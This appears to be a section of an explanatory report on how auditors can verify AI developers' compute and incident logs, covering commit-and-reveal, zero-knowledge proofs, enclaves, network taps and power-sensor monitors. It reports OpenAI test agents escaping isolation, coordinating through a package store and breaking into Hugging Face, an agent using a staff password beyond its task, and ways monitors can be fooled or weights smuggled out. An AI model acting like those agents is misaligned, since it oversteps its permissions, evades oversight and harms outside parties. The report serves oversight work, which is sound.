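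## Can auditors check records that the developer will not show in full?

An auditor who finds a rental invoice has to read the log to check for a matching record, but the developer may not want to show the log. The record of a training run's start could reveal the size of the next model to a competitor. An incident report may describe a security hole that nobody has fixed yet, or name the employee whose password an AI agent used. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls it an obvious problem that companies won't give even an auditor unrestricted access to their models and data.

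Checkpoints and consistency proofs do not reveal what the records contain. With these alone, an auditor can confirm that the log holds eight unchanged records, but not that the records are meaningful.

### Commit first, choose later

In commit-and-reveal, the developer publishes a hash of each record when writing it but keeps the text private. Later the auditor picks some records at random, the developer hands them over, and the auditor checks each one against its hash. The auditor has to choose after the developer publishes the hashes, because a developer that knew the choice in advance could prepare those records and neglect the rest.

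Suppose a log has 1,000 records, and for 50 of them the developer published the hash of random data, planning to write a convenient text later. If the auditor asks to see 59 records chosen at random, there is about a 95% chance that they include at least one of the 50, and the developer can't produce a readable record that matches its hash. The other 941 records stay private. If the developer fears that the auditor will pick the most sensitive records, the two can agree to base the choice on a public lottery draw.

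The method fails if the developer can refuse requests, since it would refuse those for the 50 bad records. The auditor should count each refusal as a failed check, or offer to read the record on the developer's premises.

Anthropic already publishes hashes of security findings before it publishes the details. Its Claude models search open-source software for security flaws. Publishing a flaw before the software's maintainers have fixed it would help attackers. Anthropic (2026) listed 7,349 hashes in its public ledger on 2 November. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash covers a document with the finding's description, location, reproduction steps and severity ratings. The document has a fixed format, because a single extra space would change the hash. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published hash.

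Readers of Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure ledger can't choose which findings Anthropic reveals, and the hashes don't force it to reveal any. About three weeks after the ledger's launch, Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted ten findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without details appearing. Anthropic's policy allows extensions, so some of the ten may have been within the rules. The ledger's dates are also weak evidence, because Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash.

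### Why a short record needs a salt

A hash hides a long report but may not hide a short record, because outsiders can guess the record and hash each guess. Suppose the developer publishes the hash of "incidents: 2". A competitor can hash "incidents: 0", "incidents: 1" and "incidents: 2", and the last one will match. Weekly chip-hours are hardly safer, since they are a whole number from 0 to 168,000 and a laptop can hash all 168,001 possibilities in under a second.

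The remedy is a salt, a random string that the developer puts in front of the record before hashing it:

published hash = H(salt ‖ "incidents: 2")

A salt of 128 random bits has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38, far too many to try. To reveal the record, the developer sends it to the auditor with the salt, and the auditor recalculates the hash. The developer can't later change the record to "incidents: 1", because it would have to find another salt that gave the same hash.

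*RFC 9901* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell), an Internet standard for revealing parts of signed data, requires a new salt for every value. If the developer used the same salt for every week's figure, revealing one week's figure and the salt would let the auditor guess all the others.

Records in a Merkle tree need salts too, because the inclusion proof for record 3 contains h(2), the hash of the record next to it. Without a salt, an auditor who was supposed to see only record 3 could work out record 2 by hashing "Training run B starts on … chips" with every number from 1 to 1,000 until a hash matched h(2).

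### Showing some fields and hiding others

A developer can also hash each field of a record separately, each with its own salt, and sign the list of hashes. It then reveals the fields it is willing to show. For record 6, the auditor might receive this:

| Field | What the auditor receives |
|---|---|
| Date | 19 November |
| Type | Incident |
| Event | An AI agent used a staff member's password to open a database outside its task |
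| Staff member | A hash |
| Database | A hash |

The signature covers the hashes of the fields, so it stays valid whichever fields the developer reveals. The auditor can therefore see each redaction and ask about it or demand the field later. How much the developer may redact depends on its contract with the auditor.

Auditors can't check a partly disclosed record unless the developer hashed the disclosed parts separately. For example, after reporting a flaw to a maintainer, Anthropic shows the report's status, the severity ratings and the discovery date, but doesn't yet name the project or the type of flaw. Readers can't verify the ratings or the date until Anthropic releases the full document, because one hash covers all of it.

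Fett and colleagues designed RFC 9901 mainly for identity data, where an authority signs facts about a person and the person decides which to show. To protect privacy, the standard hides the names of hidden fields as well as their values. This doesn't suit an audit, because the auditor would see two hashes for record 6 and not know which fields they concealed. An audit log works better with a fixed list of fields whose names stay readable.

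Software that follows the standard can also hide a redaction. In one example, a person lists three nationalities, German, French and American, but withholds French. The checking program returns a list of two with no sign of a gap. An auditor's program should show the gap.

The standard also allows decoy hashes, which hide how many fields a record has. A developer could pass off a redacted field as a decoy. Fett and colleagues recommend making each decoy by hashing a random number. A developer that keeps this number can later prove that the hash was a decoy.

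### Deleting a record and keeping its hash

A privacy law or a contract may require the developer to delete a record. The developer can do this by destroying the text and the salt but keeping the hash. Nobody can then read the record, but consistency proofs still work. The salt has to be destroyed too because anyone who had it could hash it with each name on the staff list until one matched the remaining hash.

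Auditors may hold their own copies of the log. If the developer encrypted each record with a separate key before sending it, the developer can make every copy of a record unreadable by destroying that record's key. This works only if no auditor has kept the key or the readable text. Auditors can't confirm that the developer hasn't secretly kept a copy of the key.

Anthropic never removes a hash from its ledger, even when it retracts published details and withholds the report. Anyone who downloaded the report earlier can still prove that it is the one Anthropic committed to.

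A developer could misuse a deletion rule to delete an embarrassing incident report. Auditors can ask it to log every deletion, with the number of the deleted record, the legal reason and the person who approved it. They can also insist that it delete only what the law covers. If the report has a separate hash for each field, the developer can delete a staff member's name and leave the rest readable.

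### Proving a fact about hidden figures

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that hidden data have a stated property and reveals nothing else about them. Suppose an auditor needs the total chip-hours for the three weeks in the example log, but the developer wants to hide the weekly figures. For each weekly figure *x*, the developer publishes a Pedersen commitment instead of an ordinary hash:

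C = *g*^*x* · *u*^*r*

Here *g* and *u* are public numbers, and *r* is a random number that does the work of a salt. The arithmetic wraps around at a very large fixed number, which makes it infeasible to work backwards from C. Multiplying the commitments adds up the figures inside them:

C₁ · C₂ · C₃ = *g*^(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃) · *u*^(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃)

The developer reveals only the total, 420,000, and the sum of the three random numbers. The auditor computes the right-hand side from these and compares it with the product of the published commitments. If the two match, the weekly figures add up to 420,000.

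With this calculation alone, the developer could understate the total by committing to a negative figure for one week. The developer must therefore give a zero-knowledge proof that each figure lies between 0 and 168,000. A computer can produce such proofs for a few numbers in a fraction of a second. But the proofs only cover the figures in the log, and the developer could have logged false ones.

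### Proofs about AI training

A more ambitious aim is to prove that a hidden model came from the training the developer declared. In *ZkAudit*, one of the systems in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer first commits to its training data and the finished model, and proves that training on those data produced the model. Auditors can later ask questions about the data or the model, and the developer proves that its answers are correct.

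The difficulty is the amount of computing required, because the prover has to rewrite the whole computation as equations between whole numbers and account for every intermediate value. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected figures on the computing required by zkLLM, VeriLoRA and other systems. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, give a figure for Kaizen and tested their own system. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

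| System | What it proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | A committed model gave this output for this input | 13 billion parameters | About 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step, which changes only a small add-on to the model | 3–13 billion parameters | 2–4 minutes |
| Kaizen | One full training step | VGG-11, an image-recognition network | About 15 minutes |
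| zkLLMPoT | A committed model reaches a stated score on the auditor's data | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the operations tested |

The VeriLoRA proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the fine-tuning step. At that ratio, proving a 30-day run would take about 82 years on the same hardware. Proofs about running a model have become much faster than proofs about training one. Xia and colleagues list a commercial system, Attestable, that handles 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters on a single AI chip.

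Liang and colleagues have the developer prove the finished model's test score, which avoids the computation needed to prove each training step. The developer commits to the model, the auditor chooses the test data, and the developer then proves the model's score on that data. Because the developer commits before the auditor chooses the data, it can't tune the model to the test. The auditor can check the proof in under half a second. The proof doesn't establish how the developer trained the model or how much compute it used, so it can't confirm the compute records in a log.

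*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes verifying a large training run by sampling it. The developer would commit to its data, starting model and training procedure, and would hash some intermediate results at every step. The auditor would later name a step and pick random entries from that step's hashed results. The developer would then rerun the step and prove that those entries follow from what it had committed to.

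If a developer had altered 1% of the entries in a result, a sample of 4,605 entries would miss all the altered ones with probability 0.99^4,605, or about 10^−20. If the developer had altered only one entry in 10,000, the sample would miss them all about 63% of the time.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the method would add 2–10% to the cost of training and could be ready for a first deployment in about 36 months. Nobody has built the design, and it comes with a list of 13 open problems. The riskiest concerns backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each parameter. Nobody had produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model in the arithmetic that AI chips use. That arithmetic rounds its results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different answer. Existing proofs use exact whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different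 calculation from the one the chips performed.

The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token. It also depends on an independent record of traffic between the machines, because without one, a developer could commit to a computation that never took place. A developer that secretly trained a fourth model on rented chips would make no commitments for it.

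### Letting trusted hardware read the log

An enclave is an isolated part of a processor whose memory the machine's other software can't read or change. The developer and the auditor could agree on a small program that reads the full log inside an enclave and reports only a result such as the number of incidents in November. This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, because the processor runs the program almost normally.

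The auditor needs evidence that the enclave ran the agreed program. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, explains how remote attestation provides it:

1. The auditor sends a new random number.
2. The processor hashes the program it has loaded. It signs this hash and the random number with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
3. The auditor checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the agreed program, and looks for the random number, which shows that the developer isn't resending an old report.

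The program also has to check the records against the auditor's latest checkpoint. Otherwise the developer could give the enclave an edited log and still get a valid attestation. Bicakci, who writes about AI models that help score grant applications, stresses that attestation can show which model processed which application but not whether the score was fair.

An auditor who relies on an enclave has to trust its manufacturer. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that this includes trusting how the manufacturer manages its keys. It adds that enclaves usually offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. That is a serious weakness if the enclave is in the developer's own building, so an independent data centre would be a better place for it.

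The FAR.AI report also describes current enclaves as unsuitable for practical large-scale training. That limitation matters little for checking a log, since a program that counts incident reports doesn't need AI chips.

### What size and timing give away

Encryption hides a record's contents but not its length. A weekly total takes up a few dozen bytes and an incident report may take up thousands, so anyone who sees the sizes of the encrypted records can count the incidents. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) describes the same leak in medicine, where a large record may indicate a scan or a long clinical note.

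Kao proposes replacing each record with a fixed number of fixed-length hashes, plus a signature. With eight hashes of 32 bytes each, a weekly total and a forty-page report would both take up 256 bytes before the signature. The basic scheme doesn't use salts, so a reader could guess the contents of short fields unless the developer added them. The developer also has to store the full text. If it sends the encrypted text to an auditor, the size becomes visible again unless the developer pads every record to the same length.

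Making records equal in size does not hide when the developer wrote them. In the example log, training runs start on Mondays, weekly totals arrive on Sundays, and the two incident reports are the only records from a Thursday. A witness who received daily checkpoints would see the log grow by one record on 12 November and again on 19 November, and could guess that something had gone wrong on both days.

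To prevent this, the developer could add the same number of records every day, filling the unused places with dummies. The dates and times inside the records can also reveal this information. Fett and colleagues suggest rounding times down to the start of the day or shifting them at random within 24 hours. An auditor then couldn't tell whether the developer had logged an incident after one hour or after twenty, which the auditor may need to know. The developer can instead put the exact time in a separate salted field and disclose it only to the auditor.

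## Could such a log let outsiders monitor compute use?

Outsiders could use an append-only log to monitor a developer's compute if they also had measurements that the developer doesn't control. Compute is easier to measure from outside than most of a developer's work, because a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and uses a lot of electricity. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, describes computing power as one of the most promising areas for verification.

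### What a compute record should contain

Record 0 in the example log, "Training run A starts on 600 chips", gives an auditor little to check. A fuller entry for the same run might have these fields:

| Field | Example | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The serial numbers of 600 chips | Check that no other run claims the same chips at the same time |
| Start and end | 2 November to 30 November, midnight to midnight | Calculate the chip-hours, here 403,200 |
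| Declared purpose | Training a language model | Compare it with power or network measurements |
| Hash of the code and settings | 32 bytes | Confirm later that the developer has handed over the same code |
| Hashes of saved models | One for each day of the run | Rerun part of the training between two saved models, and link the run to a finished model |

The developer can't add the end date to a record it has already written, so it logs the end of the run in a second record that refers to the first.

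### Shavit's proposal

The idea of checking compute records against the chips goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. Shavit wanted governments to be able to verify compliance with rules on large training runs without seeing a company's models or data. In this design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software), rather than the developer's staff, writes the records.

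1. At random moments that the developer can't predict, the firmware pauses the chip and hashes the part of the AI model in its memory. It stores the hash where only the firmware can write, or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. They check the serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
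4. For each hash, the developer must produce a transcript of training that leads to it. The inspectors test the transcript without seeing the data in it.

Smaller runs leave traces on fewer chips, so inspectors would need to examine more chips to detect them. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and each saves a hash every ten days on average. Shavit calculates that inspectors would need to examine about 770 chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting a prohibited run of about 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications) within 30 days of its end. For a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10^23 operations, they would need to examine about 24,300 a year.

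Shavit acknowledges that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. The firmware also can't easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

### Adding up the chip-hours

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes compute accounting, a check that can work without new firmware. Auditors estimate how much computing a known set of chips did and check that the declared uses add up to nearly all of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the aim as showing that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

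Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips in one data centre and an auditor examines 30 days of records. The chips can supply 10,000 × 30 × 24 = 7,200,000 chip-hours. The developer has logged the following uses:

| Declared use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Training run D, on 5,000 chips | 3,600,000 |
| Answering users' requests | 3,000,000 |
| Research experiments | 350,000 |
| Maintenance and failures | 100,000 |
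| **Total** | **7,050,000** |

The other 150,000 chip-hours are missing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for converting them into operations: peak speed × utilisation × seconds × number of chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that a job achieves. With a peak of 10^15 operations a second, Shavit's figure for Nvidia's H100 chip, and 40% utilisation, the missing chip-hours could have supplied

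10^15 × 0.4 × 150,000 × 3,600 ≈ 2.2 × 10^23 operations

That is about two-thirds of the computing used to train GPT-3, but only 2% of what the data centre could do in the month. Whether it matters depends on the rule being enforced. A former US executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and this data centre would need almost ten months at full use to reach that figure.

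The gap may also have an innocent cause, such as interruptions to training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites figures showing that Meta's training of Llama 3 had about one unexpected interruption for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the developer would have about 144 interruptions in the month. These would explain the whole gap if each one left about 1,000 chips idle for an hour, so the auditor should ask for the failure records before drawing a conclusion.

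The sum also balances if the developer mislabels a run. If the 350,000 chip-hours of "research experiments" were really used to train a secret model, the total would still be 7,050,000. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the accuracy of declared uses as a separate problem. One way to check it is to rerun random segments of a declared job on trusted chips and see whether they approximately reproduce the logged results. For training, the hashes of saved models fix where each segment must start and end.

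### How many chip-hours should a run need?

A declared run may have used fewer chip-hours than the developer logged for it. To check this, Baker and colleagues calculate how many an efficient run would need:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Suppose the auditor verifies that run D needed 4.32 × 10^24 operations. A chip with a peak of 10^15 operations a second can do 3.6 × 10^18 an hour, or 1.44 × 10^18 at 40% utilisation, so run D should have taken 3,000,000 chip-hours. The developer declared 3,600,000, which leaves 600,000 unexplained.

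But if run D achieved only 33% utilisation, it did need 3,600,000 chip-hours. Baker and colleagues say utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. They suggest that auditors assume a high figure, so that a developer can't gain hidden capacity by being more efficient than expected. An honest but inefficient developer would then fail the check, so they also suggest offering it technical help to reach the assumed efficiency.

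Repeated calculations cause another discrepancy. During training, chips often recompute an intermediate result because fetching a stored copy would be slower, so they perform more operations than the model requires. If the chips in run D repeated a quarter of its operations, they would perform 5.4 × 10^24 instead of 4.32 × 10^24. An auditor who estimated the total from power use would find an excess of 1.08 × 10^24 operations, five times what the missing 150,000 chip-hours could supply, even though the developer had hidden nothing. A compute record should therefore give both the number of operations required and the number performed, and the auditor and developer can agree on a limit for the ratio between them.

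These errors make compute accounting a coarse check. It could expose a developer that used a third of its data centre for a secret project, but probably not one that used 2%.

### Network taps

A power meter can show roughly how hard the chips worked, but an auditor may also want to know what they produced. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable, on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. The taps hash everything that enters or leaves and send only the hashes to the auditor, while the developer keeps the data. The auditor can later choose hashes at random and demand the data behind them, as in commit-and-reveal.

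*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a later working draft by Cankaya, traces one request through such a system. Suppose a user asks a chatbot a question and gets a 120-token answer.

1. The question passes a tap on the way in, and the answer passes it on the way out. The tap doesn't distinguish them from the rest of the traffic.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets, the small units in which data travel. If each packet of outgoing traffic carries one token and each group has 150 packets, one hash might cover the whole answer and the first 30 tokens of the next user's answer.
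3. The hash leaves on an optical fibre that splits in two, so the auditor and the developer receive the same signal. Each notes the time. The developer recomputes the hash from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap isn't sending anything else.
4. The developer stores the traffic and an index of which requests each hash covers.
5. Months later, the auditor picks this hash. The developer loads both questions, both answers and the settings used into an isolated group of computers in its own building.
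6. These computers hash the traffic again and compare the result with the tap's hash. They then rerun the model on both questions to see whether it gives the same answers, and check that the model and its use comply with the agreed rules.
7. Only the verdict leaves the building, and only if the auditor's computers and the developer's agree on it.

If the developer can't produce data that match the hash, it fails the check. If the data match but the rerun gives a different answer, the developer may have declared false settings, or there may have been a technical fault. Cankaya leaves open how an investigation would determine which happened, and warns that a developer could dismiss real violations as malfunctions.

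### Storage and cost

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a data centre with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second all year, or 6.3 × 10^15 tokens in total. The auditor would have to store a 32-byte hash for every token, which comes to about 200 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The developer would have to store about 1,260 petabytes of outgoing traffic, because each token travels in a wrapper of about 200 bytes.

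The developer's share would cost about €22.5 million at €500 for a 28-terabyte disk. The chips alone would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each, a price that Baker and colleagues use for the H100, so the disks would add less than 1% to the cost of the chips.

This estimate is deliberately pessimistic. Hashing 150 tokens at a time would cut the auditor's share from 200 petabytes to about 1.3 petabytes. It would also stop anyone from guessing single tokens from their hashes.

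Cankaya and colleagues haven't yet tested their complete design on real hardware. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. They want the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

These taps record only what crosses the boundary. If the developer trained a secret model inside the data centre and sent nothing out, the taps would show nothing unusual until someone tried to move the results. Auditors would still need compute accounting to find the chip-hours the secret run used.

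### Output that nobody can explain

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, combines taps with a limit on hidden output. The auditor picks a recorded output at random, and the developer must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted it. If the computation predicts every token exactly, the output cannot contain the results of undeclared work, but wherever several tokens were plausible, the choice between them could have carried other information.

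Even a small amount of unexplained output per token could be enough to smuggle out a model. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, developed a way to check a model's answers for signs of such smuggling. From their results, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would remain unexplained. For 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to carry a one-terabyte model out of the data centre in under three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip works at full speed and the developer controls all the outputs.

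The unexplained part comes mainly from the rounding that also complicates zero-knowledge proofs of training. This rounding can change a token when the auditor reruns a request. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, also from ICML 2026, finds that two widely used programs for running language models can produce exactly repeatable results without slowing down, if the auditor has the right information about the original run. Most of that information, such as the chip type and software version, rarely changes. Cankaya says that only the batch size, the number of requests the chips process together, changes constantly. A developer could therefore make its answers checkable by also logging the batch size, a single whole number, at each step.

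*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* tries to show only that a data centre isn't training a frontier model. It relies on a property called compartmentalization, which the paper argues is natural for work such as answering requests but impossible for frontier training. Scher and Thiergart suggest enforcing a similar distinction physically, by giving a group of, for example, 128 chips fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry text to users, but not the volume of data that chips exchange when they train a large model together.

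### Measuring a chip's electric current

An auditor can also clamp a sensor around a chip's power cable. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this in November on one Nvidia H200 chip. The sensor collected 23.4 hours of current readings while the chip sat idle, ran a small language model or trained one.

Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to recordings of the declared work (idling, reading prompts and generating answers). The model scored each five-second window by how much it differed from this work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, even when Kimpson had disguised the training in one of five ways.

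Kimpson then ran the model as a continuous monitor, with an alarm that went off when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, which lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. In 47 cases, an alarm was already on when the episode began. For episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 alarms an hour. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The monitor raised no alarm in the remaining half hour, when the chip was generating answers, but a test that short can't rule out a rate of several alarms an hour.

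An alarm means only that the chip's work doesn't resemble what the developer declared. When Kimpson ran undeclared jobs that had nothing to do with AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. To interpret an alarm, an auditor therefore needs a record of what the chip was supposed to be doing then, which a compute log can provide.

The method's main weakness is the reference recording of declared work. If inspectors leave out one kind of work, the failure is obvious because the monitor raises false alarms. When Kimpson left out idling, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. But if the developer trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to accept training. It then misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work, so a lack of alarms doesn't prove that the monitor is working.

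Kimpson recommends that inspectors control what runs during the recording, spread it over several days, and later test the monitor with training they arrange themselves. Ordinary training isn't a sufficient test, because in one experiment with a corrupted reference, the monitor still flagged over 99% of ordinary training but missed a disguised run completely.

These results come from one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Kimpson didn't test a developer that adapted its disguises to the monitor. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a record of power use to derive an upper limit on the amount of hidden computing, rather than to identify it. Kimpson notes that this limit becomes much tighter when the auditor can rerun the declared work.

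### Should auditors trust the chips?

Researchers disagree about whether the monitoring should happen in the AI chips or outside them. Baker and colleagues think security features built into chips could eventually give the most precise results. Scher and Thiergart describe a related idea, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in which a secure processor sits beside each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips the chip communicates with, and its enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

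Cankaya argues that researchers should largely give up on building complex processors that two rival countries can both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon. Because this adds no parts and doesn't change the layout, even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it. Cankaya also points to nuclear arms control, where thirty years of work on mutually trusted electronics has succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

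In Cankaya's design, each side instead uses its own computers and checks the other's results. Both sides need to trust only simple parts, such as the fibre splitters in the network taps, which they can inspect under a microscope.

This approach needs guards, regular inspections, a data centre with no unmonitored connections, and at least three sets of computers from different suppliers in the isolated group. Baker and colleagues add that outside sensors are less precise than features in the chip, and that tapping all the traffic between individual chips would require redesigned hardware. But if existing chips turn out to be insecure, the alternative may be to replace them, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

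Cankaya's argument is strongest for the case it addresses, a treaty between countries that each suspect the other's chip industry. An auditor hired by an AI company faces a weaker opponent. If the company buys its chips from Nvidia, the auditor may reasonably treat Nvidia as a third party. This is harder to do with Google, which designs its own AI chips. Inspectors would still need to visit even if the chips were secure. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, and so relies on inspectors to find the physical damage.

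### Data centres that nobody declared

Taps, sensors and compute accounting work only in data centres that the auditor knows about. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly exclude undeclared data centres from their design. In the worked case above, the developer could have accounted for all 7,200,000 chip-hours and still trained a secret model elsewhere. Only 209 chips running for the same 30 days would match the missing 150,000 chip-hours. Baker and colleagues aim to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months, so even their plan would not cover a site that small.

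Scher and Thiergart recommend finding larger sites by tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count them at the factory and then follow them with visits, cameras or location checks. Searching for buildings would be harder, partly because developers may increasingly be able to train one model across many small data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest tracing a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction. Both approaches have difficulty with chips sold before tracking began.

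For rented chips, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that cloud providers report each customer's total compute twice a year to the US government or accredited auditors. The providers would need to share their figures because a customer can rent from several at once. Such reports could have revealed the 500 rented chips that the developer in the earlier example left out of its log.

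Baker and colleagues also recommend interviews and protection for whistleblowers. A secret data centre needs builders, maintenance staff, suppliers of electricity and chips, and people to approve the payments, and any of them might reveal it. An auditor of a single company could start by comparing the serial numbers in its log with the chip manufacturer's sales records. The auditor could then ask about any chip that the developer bought but never logged, though the comparison would miss chips sold under another company's name.

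## Could such a log let outsiders monitor incidents?

With an append-only log, outsiders could investigate the incidents that a developer recorded, but they couldn't work out how many it missed. An auditor of compute starts from a known maximum, because 1,000 chips can't deliver more than 168,000 chip-hours in a week, but the number of incidents has no such limit. The example log contains two incident reports for November, and it could contain the same records even if there had been twenty incidents.

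Chips also use electricity whether or not anyone is watching them, but an incident reaches the log only if a person or program notices something and somebody then decides that it counts as an incident. A developer can fail at either step without meaning to hide anything.

### Noticing an incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. They got around this through an internal store of software packages, which they also used as a message board. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several signs of trouble that its staff saw:

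| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | Did not escalate the matter |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning of the internal network, which they traced to agents in a cybersecurity test | Let the test continue |
| 5 July | Evidence that someone had taken administrator control of the package store | Replaced the store, restricted its use and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
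| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, after the first three signs had appeared. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could, in hindsight, have led to an earlier response.

A log of only confirmed incidents might have had no entry before 5 July. Logging each alert when it arrives, and the staff's decision in a second record, would be safer. For 27 June, the log would contain an alert about network scanning and a decision to let the test continue, with the name of the person who made the decision and their reason. An auditor could later check a random sample of the dismissed alerts. If 2% of a large number of dismissals were wrong, a sample of 149 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake.

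This doesn't help with events that set off no alert. In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) discusses three cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. By Anthropic's account, the earliest happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its own incident. The review covered 141,006 runs and was possible only because Anthropic still had the transcripts.

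In October 2026, CNA reported METR's estimate that OpenAI's monitoring system could check only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents whose models matched or exceeded GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending the company's monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use, so the monitoring apparently still doesn't cover some uses.

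A developer could therefore log how much its monitors covered as well as what they found. Suppose it records 1,000 agent runs in a week, of which monitors examined 850 and raised 12 alerts. The auditor would know that the alerts don't cover the other 150 runs. The auditor could also check the number of runs against the compute records, since every run uses chip-hours. These records would show the auditor where monitoring was missing, but not how many incidents occurred.

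### Deciding what counts

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, quote definitions of "AI incident" and "AI hazard" from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. An incident leads to harm, such as an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or damage to property. A hazard could plausibly lead to an incident. If the model in record 3 reached the internet but caused no harm, the event was a hazard, and a developer that had promised to log every "AI incident" could leave it out without breaking its promise.

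OpenAI's staff faced a harder case in May. The agents built their first message board without exploiting any flaw, using passwords that OpenAI had given them for fetching software. A security team looking for break-ins had no obvious reason to open an investigation. OpenAI now says that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It is drawing up escalation triggers that include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

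Such triggers suit an audit better than a definition based on harm. Staff can often tell within minutes that an agent tried to cross a boundary, but they may need months to find out whether the attempt harmed anyone. Anthropic is also setting criteria for what it will publish about its models' behaviour and when.

The developer can log its criteria for what counts as an incident before it applies them. Suppose it decides on 20 November that an agent's use of a staff password no longer counts. If the criteria are in the log, the change is recorded with its date, and an auditor can see that it came a day after record 6. The auditor can then ask for events that met the old criteria but not the new ones. Laws that require incident reporting have their own thresholds, so one event may need checking against several sets of criteria.

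Even honest developers could count the same events differently. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which one developer might log as a single incident and another as one incident per agent. An auditor who compared the two totals would conclude that far more had gone wrong at the second developer. The number of incident reports is therefore a poor measure of safety. A developer may also log more incidents because it looks for them more carefully.

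### What investigators need

A one-sentence record such as number 6 establishes that the developer knew about an event, but an investigator also needs to know why it happened. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes into flaws in the system, problems in its surroundings, and errors in how the agent handled a task. They then list the information needed to tell these apart. For record 6, it would include:

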